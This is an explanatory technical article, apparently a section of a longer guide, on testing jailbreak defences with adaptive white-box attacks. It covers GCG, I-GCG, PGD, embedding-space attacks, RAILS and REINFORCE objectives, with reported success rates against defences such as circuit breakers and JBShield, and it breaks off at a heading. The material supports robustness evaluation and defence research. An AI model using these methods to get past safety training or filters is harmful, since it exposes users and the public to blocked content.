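# Adaptive white-box attacks for testing the robustness of language model jailbreak defences

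## What a white-box test of a jailbreak defence measures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training or filters should block, and a jailbreak defence is anything a developer adds to stop such inputs. Researchers test defences by attacking them, and the strictest test is the adaptive white-box attack, in which the attacker can read everything inside the model and its defence and designs the attack specifically for that defence. In June 2024, Zou and colleagues presented a training method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that interrupts a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output. A strong white-box attack succeeded on only 15.7% and 9.6% of harmful requests against their two models. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler made three simple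 changes to the same attack, which then succeeded on 100% of requests against both models.

### From typed text to a number the attacker can minimise

A language model works on numbers, so a program called the tokeniser cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Before tokenisation, chat software wraps the conversation in a chat template, fixed markers that show where the developer's instructions end, where the user's message begins and where the assistant should answer. An ordinary attacker can write only the user's message.

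The arithmetic between embeddings and output probabilities is differentiable. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore compute how a slight change in each input number would change any output number, and the list of those sensitivities is a gradient. Developers train models with gradients taken over the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes gradients over the input, for which he needs a single quantity to push down. The usual choice is the token-forcing loss. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, write it as follows for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard attack of this kind:

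L(x) = −log p(y | q ⊕ x)

Here q is the harmful request, x is an adversarial suffix (a short token sequence that the attacker appends to the request and optimises), ⊕ joins the two, and y is a reply the attacker wants, normally an agreeable opening phrase. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7 as the probability the model gives y rises from 1% to 50%. Attackers target an opening phrase because they expect that a model that starts by agreeing will then comply.

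The attack on circuit breakers was an embedding-space attack, which changes the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing tokens. The resulting input may not correspond to anything a person could type. Schwinn and Geisler say this attack is unrealistically strong against a proprietary model. It matters for open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own machines, and it serves as a sanity check on other tests.

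*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), counts a jailbreak as successful if the model's answer fulfils the intent of a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker transforms the request into a jailbreak prompt and collects the answer. A judge, which may be a program or another model, then checks the answer against the original request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, since the transformation may have hidden what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful, and measured robustness is 1 − ASR.

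### Defences, and the attackers they claim to stop

Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Pre-filters screen the user's message before the model receives it. For example, a perplexity filter rejects text that is too improbable under a reference model, which catches suffixes that look like gibberish. System-prompt defences add safety instructions to the developer's message. Fine-tuning defences, such as circuit breakers, change the model's weights. Intra-process defences monitor or steer the computation while the model generates its answer, and post-filters inspect the finished answer and can block or rewrite it. Some defences also make random changes to the input to try to stop a finely tuned suffix from working.

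No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited powers, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because somebody could always corrupt the weights.

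On knowledge, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three settings:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, can observe internal states and can compute the gradient of any value in the model.
- **Black-box with scores:** the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the model's probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, along with its output.
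- **Black-box with text only:** the attacker gets the answer and nothing else, like a member of the public using a chat website.

White-box tests assume that the attacker knows the defence's design. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues do allow a defender some secrets if, like a cryptographic key, they are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every query qualify, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Nasr and colleagues also allow the attacker a lot of computing power. They argue that a defence isn't secure through computational difficulty if a GPU cluster can break it in 24 hours.

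An attack outside the defence's threat model may be informative, but it does not refute the defence's claim. Schwinn and Geisler's embedding-space attack counts as a break of circuit breakers because Zou and colleagues had themselves tested the defence against such attacks.

An attacker with full access may still fail to adapt the attack to the defence, or may adapt it poorly. JBShield computes two scores from a model's hidden states, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers tried a GCG variant that aimed to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak one, and reported 0% success on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar noticed that an attacker needs to keep only one score below its threshold. They rewrote the loss so that the search suppressed the model's internal refusal signal and lowered the toxicity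 score below its threshold, while letting the jailbreak score stay high. On the same model, the new attack succeeded against the detector for 46.2% of requests on average across five configurations, and for 53.4% in the strongest configuration.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Worst-case robustness concerns whether any successful input exists within the threat model, even if nobody has found it. Random testing is nearly useless for settling this. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion inputs, so a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately is much more likely to find one, but may still miss it.

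Suppose an off-the-shelf attack gets a defended model to answer 10 of 100 harmful requests, so its measured robustness is 90%. An adaptive white-box attack on the same model gets answers to 60, which lowers the figure to 40%. If 4 of the 10 requests that the off-the-shelf attack got answered withstood the adaptive one, the two attacks together succeeded on 64 requests, and robustness is at most 36%. The tests don't show whether the remaining 36 requests would withstand other attacks, so the true worst-case robustness could be anywhere from 0% to 36%. Only a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, can raise the lower bound. If one covered 5 of the requests, the range would be 5% to 36%.

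*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommends attack bundling, which counts a request as broken if any attack breaks it. The common alternative is to report only the single most successful attack, which can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. If 100 attacks each break a different one of 100 requests, the best attack has a success rate of 1%, even though the defence has failed on every request.

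The robustness measured by an attack is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and it is informative when it is low. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a strong white-box attack on four deterministic defences across three models, with 50 harmful requests. Measured robustness was 0% in every combination but one, where it was 2%. Since robustness cannot go below zero, these results leave almost no uncertainty about the worst case for those requests, apart from the judge's errors. Against three randomised defences, the same attack left measured robustness between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues consider these bounds loose because the randomness may have hindered the search for successful inputs without removing them.

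White-box results also bear on weaker attackers, in the opposite direction. A person with less information should do no better than one with more, so robustness against the white-box attacker is a conservative estimate of robustness against the rest:

worst-case robustness ≤ robustness against white-box attacks ≤ robustness against less informed attackers

This is why Chen and colleagues do not conclude that a defence with 0% white-box robustness is useless in practice. The left-hand inequality holds for any attack that stays within the threat model. The right-hand one compares the best attackers of each kind, so it may not hold in an evaluation, which runs one particular program. A white-box program that searches badly can do worse than a person, so a white-box score is conservative only if the attack is strong. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated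 search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants in their competition, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

(Some papers measure the damage an attack can do instead of the robustness that remains. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, for example, describe attacks as giving a lower bound. The logic is the same.)

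### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person still sees the same object but the classifier assigns a different label. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255 of its range. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error and brings the image back within the limit after each step.

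Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences stopped such attacks by spoiling the gradient, while the adversarial examples were still there to find. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and traced it to three causes, each with a remedy:

- **Shattered gradients:** a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability leaves the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker runs the operation as normal but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a denoising step that barely alters the image, it is enough to pretend that the step does nothing.
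- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence draws random numbers at test time, so that one gradient sample misleads. The attacker averages over many draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the defence runs a long chain of computation, such as an optimisation loop on the input, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of another variable that avoids the loop.

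Of nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed signs that a white-box attack is not working: a black-box attack does better, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed, or the attack fails even when it may change the image without limit.

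Defence papers then began to include their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, nearly all of which had such an evaluation, without needing new techniques. Often the original researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had optimised a loss that matched attack success so poorly that even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Sometimes a black-box search worked better than following the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

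Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much a fixed test could catch. Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks with no settings to tune, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. For all but one of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. It also gave lower figures in all nine evaluations of randomised models. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some of the errors had simple causes. Another classifier was so confident that the computer rounded most of its gradient to zero, and dividing its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the PGD attack effective again.

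Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test that does not replace adaptive attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. They excluded models with zero gradients, randomness or an inner optimisation loop because no standard test handled those reliably. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Defending image models remains an unsolved problem. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it, has withstood adaptive tests, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly, reduces accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models.

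### Why language is harder

The pixel limit in image research keeps changes small enough to preserve the correct answer, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so any input counts, and no natural distance separates fair attacks from unfair ones. Some inputs succeed without revealing anything, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has already supplied. Rando and colleagues also argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what it means for a model never to produce certain content, let alone test it. This is their reply to the view that jailbreaks ought to be easier to stop because the model only has to avoid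 that content.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded on a language model than on a classifier. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a reply can comply with a request and be incorrect, or be evasive and still help a criminal. Both human and automated judges make mistakes about such replies. However, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues observe that defenders can use filters that check the meaning of a request and its answer, which was not possible when the output was a single label.

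The greatest difficulty for a white-box test is that tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace a token with a different one, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of the replacement. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG in its usual configuration, 500 steps with 512 candidates each, tries 256,000 of them. Image researchers could treat the failure of an unrestricted attack as proof of a faulty test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often fall well short of 100% success even when the models are undefended, so the same check does not work there. Embedding-space attacks restore some of that check because they make the input continuous again, and Schwinn and Geisler's version also reached 100% on three ordinary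 open-weight models. When an attack uses real tokens, a low success rate may reflect a sound defence or a poor search, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the rate alone.

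## How the attacks search for a prompt

A white-box attack on a language model needs a score for ranking candidate prompts and a procedure for finding prompts that score well. Most attacks use the token-forcing loss as the score. The standard procedure is GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Researchers have since changed both, but GCG remains the point of comparison. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents GCG as the representative token-level attack.

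### The token-forcing loss in full

*Claudini* (2026), which compares more than 30 attacks of this kind, gives the loss in a form that covers the whole chat. With slightly simpler notation, it is:

L(x) = −Σ log p_θ(t_i | C(x) ⊕ t_<i), summed over i = 1, …, T

- x is the adversarial suffix, the only part that the attacker changes.
- C(x) is everything the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the harmful request and the suffix, all wrapped in the chat template.
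- t_1, …, t_T are the T tokens of the target reply, and t_<i stands for those before the i-th.
- ⊕ joins two token sequences.
- θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed.
- p_θ(t_i | …) is the probability that the model gives to t_i as its next token.

This is the earlier loss −log p(y | q ⊕ x), split into one term per target token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each term assumes that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens, even if it would not have. The attacker can therefore append the target to the prompt and compute all T probabilities in a single run of the model, without generating a reply.

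This shortcut makes the loss quick to compute, but a lower loss doesn't always bring the model closer to producing the target. Suppose a target has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives each token a probability of 60%, so the loss is 5.1. With suffix B, the first token gets 30% and the other nine get 99% each, so the loss is only 1.3. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Suffix A then produces the whole target, since a token with 60% must be the most probable. Suffix B fails at the first token if the other 70% goes to a token that begins a refusal.

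The attacker also has to choose a target output. Zou and colleagues use an agreeable opening that restates the request, so that the model stays on the subject. They decided against a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers and the model may assign a low probability to the chosen one. They also decided against targeting only the first token, because a suffix can make a model begin with "Sure" if it contains an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless instead.

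### One step of GCG

A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow almost 640,000 single-token swaps. Testing them all at every step would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps.

To take a gradient over tokens, the attacker writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's index. Looking up an embedding in a table is not a differentiable operation. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, however, multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding, and multiplication is differentiable. The result is a number g_i(b) for every position i and every vocabulary token b. It measures how fast the loss would change if the attacker mixed a little of token b into position i. If the current token there is a, the estimated loss after a full swap is:

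L(after the swap) ≈ L(x) + g_i(b) − g_i(a)

Since g_i(a) is the same for every replacement at that position, the tokens with the lowest g_i(b) have the lowest estimated loss. A step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest gradient values. This gives 5,120 candidate swaps.
3. Draw 512 of them at random and run the model on each changed suffix to get its actual loss.
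4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

Common implementations also discard suffixes that would turn into different tokens when converted to text and back.

Over the usual 500 steps, GCG makes 256,000 loss evaluations and 500 gradient computations. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) timed the attack on Llama 3 with an H100 GPU. Each step took about 1.3 seconds, with 0.1 seconds spent computing the gradient and 1.2 evaluating the candidates. At that speed, one request takes about 11 minutes, and a benchmark of 200 requests takes about 36 hours on one GPU.

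GCG moves to the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. An evaluator who tests only the final suffix may therefore miss a better one from earlier in the run.

Small choices in the search procedure can greatly affect an attack's success rate. The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt, an older method, is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. In the 2023 experiments, both methods used the same loss, suffix length and number of evaluations, but GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat output 57% of the harmful target strings exactly, and AutoPrompt only 3%. Someone who tested the model only with AutoPrompt would have thought it nearly immune. Later attacks do better than GCG did in these experiments.

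### A worked step with a harmless target

Suppose the request is "Say hello", the target reply is the single word "Ahoy", and the vocabulary has five tokens: tea, map, sea, ship and sun. The suffix has two positions and currently reads "tea map". Its loss is 3.0, so the model gives "Ahoy" a probability of 5%. The numbers in this example are invented.

At position 1, the gradient value is 0.2 for the current token, tea, and −1.6 for ship. The estimated loss after swapping tea for ship is therefore 3.0 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. The attacker does the same for the other swaps and shortlists the best two at each position.

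| Swap | Estimated loss | Shortlisted | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: tea → ship | 1.2 | yes | 3.4 |
| Position 1: tea → sea | 1.8 | yes | 2.2 |
| Position 2: map → ship | 2.4 | yes | 2.5 |
| Position 2: map → sun | 2.6 | yes | 2.9 |
| Position 2: map → sea | 3.2 | no | 1.6 |

The other three possible swaps have estimates between 2.9 and 3.5 and also miss the shortlist. With so few candidates, the attacker can test all four on the list. The swap with the best estimate, ship at position 1, actually increases the loss. GCG keeps sea at position 1, which lowers the loss to 2.2 and raises the probability of "Ahoy" to 11%. The best swap, sea at position 2, would have raised the probability to 20%, but GCG never tried it because its estimate was worse than the current loss. The next step computes a new gradient from "sea map", which may bring that swap onto the shortlist.

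The estimates go wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces the whole embedding and alters how the model processes the tokens around it. An inaccurate gradient wastes evaluations, but the damage is limited because GCG tests the candidates and chooses one by its actual loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this with a variant of GCG that uses a predicted gradient instead of a computed one and leaves the other steps unchanged.

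### Better targets, several swaps and a better start

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues found a working suffix for 56% of requests when they ran GCG separately for each. When they optimised one suffix on 25 requests, it worked on 84% of 100 other requests. The sets of requests differed, but the gap suggests that many of the separate searches failed even though a working suffix existed.

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, which introduced a method called I-GCG. I-GCG first finds a suffix for an easy request, then uses it as the starting point for harder ones. It also makes several swaps per step. After testing single swaps as usual, it combines the best two, then the best three, and so on up to the best seven, and keeps the combination with the lowest loss. I-GCG also changes the target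 reply to include a phrase in which the model describes its own answer as harmful.

Jia and colleagues tested each change on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| With the new target | 82% | 955 |
| With several swaps per step | 72% | 418 |
| With the suffix from an easy request | 68% | 64 |
| With all three | 100% | 55 |

The new target raised the success rate most but slowed the search, and the other two changes saved more time than it added. Someone must still run a search to produce the starting suffix. These figures are also dated, but the method is still in use. Chen and colleagues used an extension of it to reduce the robustness of four defences to almost zero. *Claudini* calls this method MC-GCG and uses "I-GCG" for a different method from 2024.

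### Mixing tokens and rounding at the end

GCG needs hundreds of evaluations per step because it can't make a partial swap from one token to another. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) allows partial swaps during the search and goes back to real tokens afterwards. Instead of a single token, each position holds a set of non-negative weights over the vocabulary that add up to 1, and the model receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings. The attacker can then change every position at once by following the gradient, as in the PGD attack on images.

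A gradient step usually leaves weights that are negative or don't sum to 1, so the attack projects them back to the nearest valid set. For example, if a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This tends to remove most tokens from the mixture. A second projection uses the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where p is each token's weight, to limit how evenly the weights can spread over the remaining tokens. On one prompt for Falcon-7B-Instruct, the two projections cut the number of tokens with non-zero weight at each position from about 65,000 to 10.

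Finally, the attack rounds each position to its heaviest token and computes the loss of the resulting real suffix. The discretisation gap is the difference between this loss and the mixture's loss. In the "Ahoy" example, a mixture of 60% ship and 40% sea at position 1 might have a loss of 0.8. Rounding it to ship alone might raise the loss to 3.4. To guard against this, the attack rounds after every step and keeps the best real suffix so far, but many steps can pass before the rounded suffix improves.

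In the 2024 tests, PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. On Vicuna 1.3 7B, it succeeded on 87% of requests at 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, an earlier attack on mixed tokens. PGD's time is an average over 25 prompts attacked in parallel. The test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In the 2025 REINFORCE paper, which uses a model as the judge, neither attack was better overall. With the usual target, PGD succeeded more often than GCG on Llama 3 8B (57% to 35%) but less often on Llama 2 7B (17% to 32%). Testing with GCG alone would therefore make the two models look almost equally robust, even though PGD succeeded much more often on Llama 3.

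### Leaving real tokens behind

An embedding-space attack never rounds. The attacker appends a few vectors to the embeddings of the request and changes them freely. PGD's mixtures always lie between the embeddings of real tokens, but these vectors can go anywhere. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, update them with signed gradient descent:

e_new = e − α · sign(∇L)

Here e holds the attack vectors, ∇L is the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to them, and α is the step size. The sign function replaces every positive number with 1 and every negative number with −1, so each coordinate moves by exactly α, however large its gradient. With α = 0.001 and gradient values of 3.0 and −0.01, coordinates of 0.200 and −0.500 become 0.199 and −0.499. Schwinn and colleagues tried five update rules and found this one the most stable. They leave the embeddings of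 the request itself unchanged, since altering them could make the model's text worse.

With separate vectors optimised for each request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for every model in the 2024 experiments except Vicuna, where it reached 99.4% with a single vector. These rates count a request as broken if the model gave a harmful answer at any point during the optimisation. Checking only the first point at which the model produced the target opening removed the benefit of repeated tries, and the rate on Llama 2 could then be as low as 68.5%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained no refusal phrases, which can let nonsense count as a success.

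### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also search over real tokens without using the gradient. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) describe RAILS, which makes random single-token swaps, computes the loss of each new suffix and keeps the best. RAILS needs the model's output scores but no access to its internals. On Llama 2, with 250,000 evaluations and 20-token suffixes, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4) and GCG on 45% (±5), so the gradient made no clear difference.

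In 2025, Geisler and colleagues found that choosing swaps at random on Llama 3 8B was consistently worse than choosing them with a gradient. However, Chen and colleagues' attack did better without gradients in tests on defended models. How much gradients help seems to depend on the model and the defence. A random search is a useful check when a defence may have distorted the gradient.

RAILS also changes the loss to deal with the problem of suffix B above. Once the model's greedy output departs from the target, the new loss gives every later target token a fixed penalty of 100. Improving the end of a reply therefore doesn't lower this loss while the beginning is still wrong. The full method combines this loss with the usual one.

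The largest gain came from checking the model's real answers after the search. RAILS saves every suffix it has tested and selects 100 of them, the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 more from randomly chosen steps. The model then answers the request with each suffix attached, and a judge identifies the suffixes that work. Together with the new loss, this check raised success on Llama 2 from 42% to 78% with one final attempt per request, and to 80% with several. Without the new loss, the rate was still 77%, so the check accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The headline comparison, 90.2% for RAILS against 43.9% for GCG, is less informative because it allows RAILS up to 20 final prompts per request.

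### Why an agreeable opening is a weak proxy

The RAILS result suggests that the search often passes through working suffixes that the token-forcing loss fails to identify. A model that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply, but the loss does not require this. Geisler and colleagues give an example in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a nearly ideal result for the attack, but the model gave the opening and then continued harmlessly.

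A model may also comply without using the target phrase. Some models in the 2025 tests refused in their first sentences but then answered the request. Since the target is usually the same for every model, the search may use up its budget trying to force words that a particular model avoids, and miss an easier route to a harmful answer. Developers can make this worse if they train a model specifically to avoid agreeable openings.

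An evaluator can tell some of these cases apart by looking at the loss as well as the success rate. If the loss stays high, the search has failed to force the target, and a longer or different search may help. If the loss is low but the answers are still harmless, more searching with the same target may achieve little. A lower token-forcing loss therefore doesn't always mean a stronger attack, a weakness that Tramèr and colleagues often found in the losses used to test image defences.

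### Rewarding judged answers

The REINFORCE objective replaces the fixed target with the model's own answers and a judge's verdict on them. The attacker looks for a prompt x that maximises the average reward:

E[R(y)], where y is an answer drawn from p_θ(y | x)

R(y) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how harmful answer y is. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their average is the probability that the prompt leads to a harmful answer, which the attacker wants to raise.

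The attacker can't take an ordinary gradient of this average, because the model draws each answer by picking discrete tokens. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gets round this with the identity:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)]

The attacker samples some answers, gives each a reward, and changes the prompt to make the high-reward answers more probable. With only a few samples, the estimate of how to change the prompt is very noisy, so Geisler and colleagues subtract from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers.

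Take the "Ahoy" example again, with a judge that rewards talking like a pirate. The model gives three answers. A full pirate greeting scores 0.9, a plain "Hello" scores 0.1, and an answer that opens with "Ahoy" but continues in ordinary English scores 0.2. The weights are:

- **Pirate greeting:** 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.75
- **Plain "Hello":** 0.1 − (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = −0.45
- **"Ahoy", then ordinary English:** 0.2 − (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = −0.30

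The attack makes the pirate greeting more likely and the other two less likely. The token-forcing loss would have favoured the answer that only opens with "Ahoy".

When an attack on a safety-trained model begins, every sampled answer may be a refusal with a reward near zero, which gives the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the subtracted average, so that the search moves away from the sampled answers if all are harmless. They also use up to four answers per step: the usual agreeable opening (extended by the model), a random answer, the greedy answer, and the best harmful answer found so far. The last two matter most. On Llama 3 8B, adding random answers to the usual opening left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the best harmful answer raised it to 56%, and then adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

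The objective works with either search procedure. These are the success rates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
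| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Each step of the new attacks takes about 9 times as much computation as an ordinary step with GCG, and 33 times as much with PGD, because the model has to generate answers and the judge has to score them. In tests on two models, the new attacks still outperformed ordinary GCG in most comparisons at equal running time.

Most of GCG's gain from the REINFORCE objective seems to come from using it to select among candidates. On Llama 3 8B, the ordinary gradient was good enough for shortlisting candidates as long as the attack used REINFORCE to choose from the shortlist. Even random token swaps beat standard GCG by a wide margin when the attack used REINFORCE to choose among them.

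The attack could learn to exploit the judge's errors. The GCG version used the same judge for its rewards and for the final count, so any systematic error would raise its success rate. The PGD version took its rewards from a different HarmBench judge and also improved on every model, though only slightly on Llama 2, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Geisler and colleagues also checked random examples and found no systematic problem.

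They then attacked a Llama 3 8B model defended by circuit breakers. Using 20-token suffixes and the same number of steps, GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 2% of requests and REINFORCE on 23%. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the attack reused those harmful answers as starting targets. These requests made up 73% of the full set, so the 50% is equivalent to about 37% of all requests. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its answers, which makes it harder to say how useful they were.

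## Tokenisation in the attack and in the running model

GCG and similar attacks optimise tokens, but chat website users type text, so the model may receive different tokens from the ones the attack chose. An evaluator who overlooks this can report an ASR that is too high or too low.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts text

Most language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build one, developers start with a vocabulary of single characters, find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, and add the joined pair as a new token. They repeat this until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Each addition creates a merge rule. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merge rules in the order they were created, until none applies.

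Suppose a tiny tokeniser has learned three rules: s + h → sh, then i + p → ip, then sh + ip → ship. It encodes the word "ship" like this:

s, h, i, p → sh, i, p → sh, ip → ship

Encoding "ship" always gives the single token "ship", which is the word's canonical tokenisation. The smaller pieces are still in the vocabulary, so four other sequences spell the same word, such as "sh, ip" and "s, h, ip". Decoding joins the pieces, so all five sequences decode to "ship". *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives a real example from Llama 3, whose tokeniser splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also tokens.

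GCG's loss does not stop the search from putting "sh" in one position and "ip" in the next. That pair is an unreachable token sequence, because no typed text produces it. A round-trip check detects such cases by decoding the tokens, re-encoding the text and comparing the two sequences.

Splitting the same text into different tokens can change what the model does. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, took twenty harmless sentences and split one token at a time, at 526 places. After each split, they measured the OLMo-2-7B base model's loss on a fixed continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely. But in one sentence, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" raised the loss by 4.02, making the continuation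 about 56 times less likely. An adversarial suffix may be more fragile than ordinary prose, because the search has fitted it to one exact token sequence.

### Merges at the edges of the suffix

A suffix can pass a round-trip check on its own and still tokenise differently when joined to the text around it. Suppose the suffix "fish map!" follows the request "Draw a star" without a space, and the chat template puts a line break after the user's message. If the vocabulary contains "starfish" and a single token for an exclamation mark followed by a line break, both ends of the suffix can merge with the neighbouring text.

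| Boundary | Parts tokenised separately | Text tokenised together |
|---|---|---|
| Request and suffix | Draw, a, star + fish, map, ! | Draw, a, starfish, map, ! |
| Suffix and template | fish, map, ! + line break | fish, map, "! and line break" |

In the first row, the last token of the request and the first token of the suffix have both disappeared. In the second, the last token of the suffix has merged with the template. In both cases, the suffix "fish map!" would pass if it were checked on its own.

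Many templates mark the end of a message with a reserved token, which has its own index and does not merge with its neighbours. Merges can then occur only where the template adds ordinary text or line breaks next to the message.

### Two opposite errors

Some evaluators feed the optimised token IDs straight into the model. A suffix may then count as a success even though no user of a chat website could reproduce it, which makes the ASR too high.

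Some evaluations decode the suffix and submit it as text. If the tokeniser turns that text into different tokens from the ones the search optimised, the suffix may fail. Such a failure overstates the defence's robustness, because the model never received the optimised sequence. A search restricted to sequences that stay the same when decoded and tokenised again might have found a suffix that works.

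For example, suppose a search finds working token sequences for 60 of 100 requests, but 20 of the sequences are unreachable. The measured ASR is 60% if the evaluator feeds in the tokens directly, but 40% if they submit the text and those 20 all fail. The evaluator then repeats the search, rejecting unreachable candidates during it, and finds reachable suffixes for 12 of the 20 requests. An attacker who can only submit text therefore has an ASR of at least 52%, so the token test overstated it by at most 8 percentage points and the text test understated it by at least 12.

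### Checking the whole conversation

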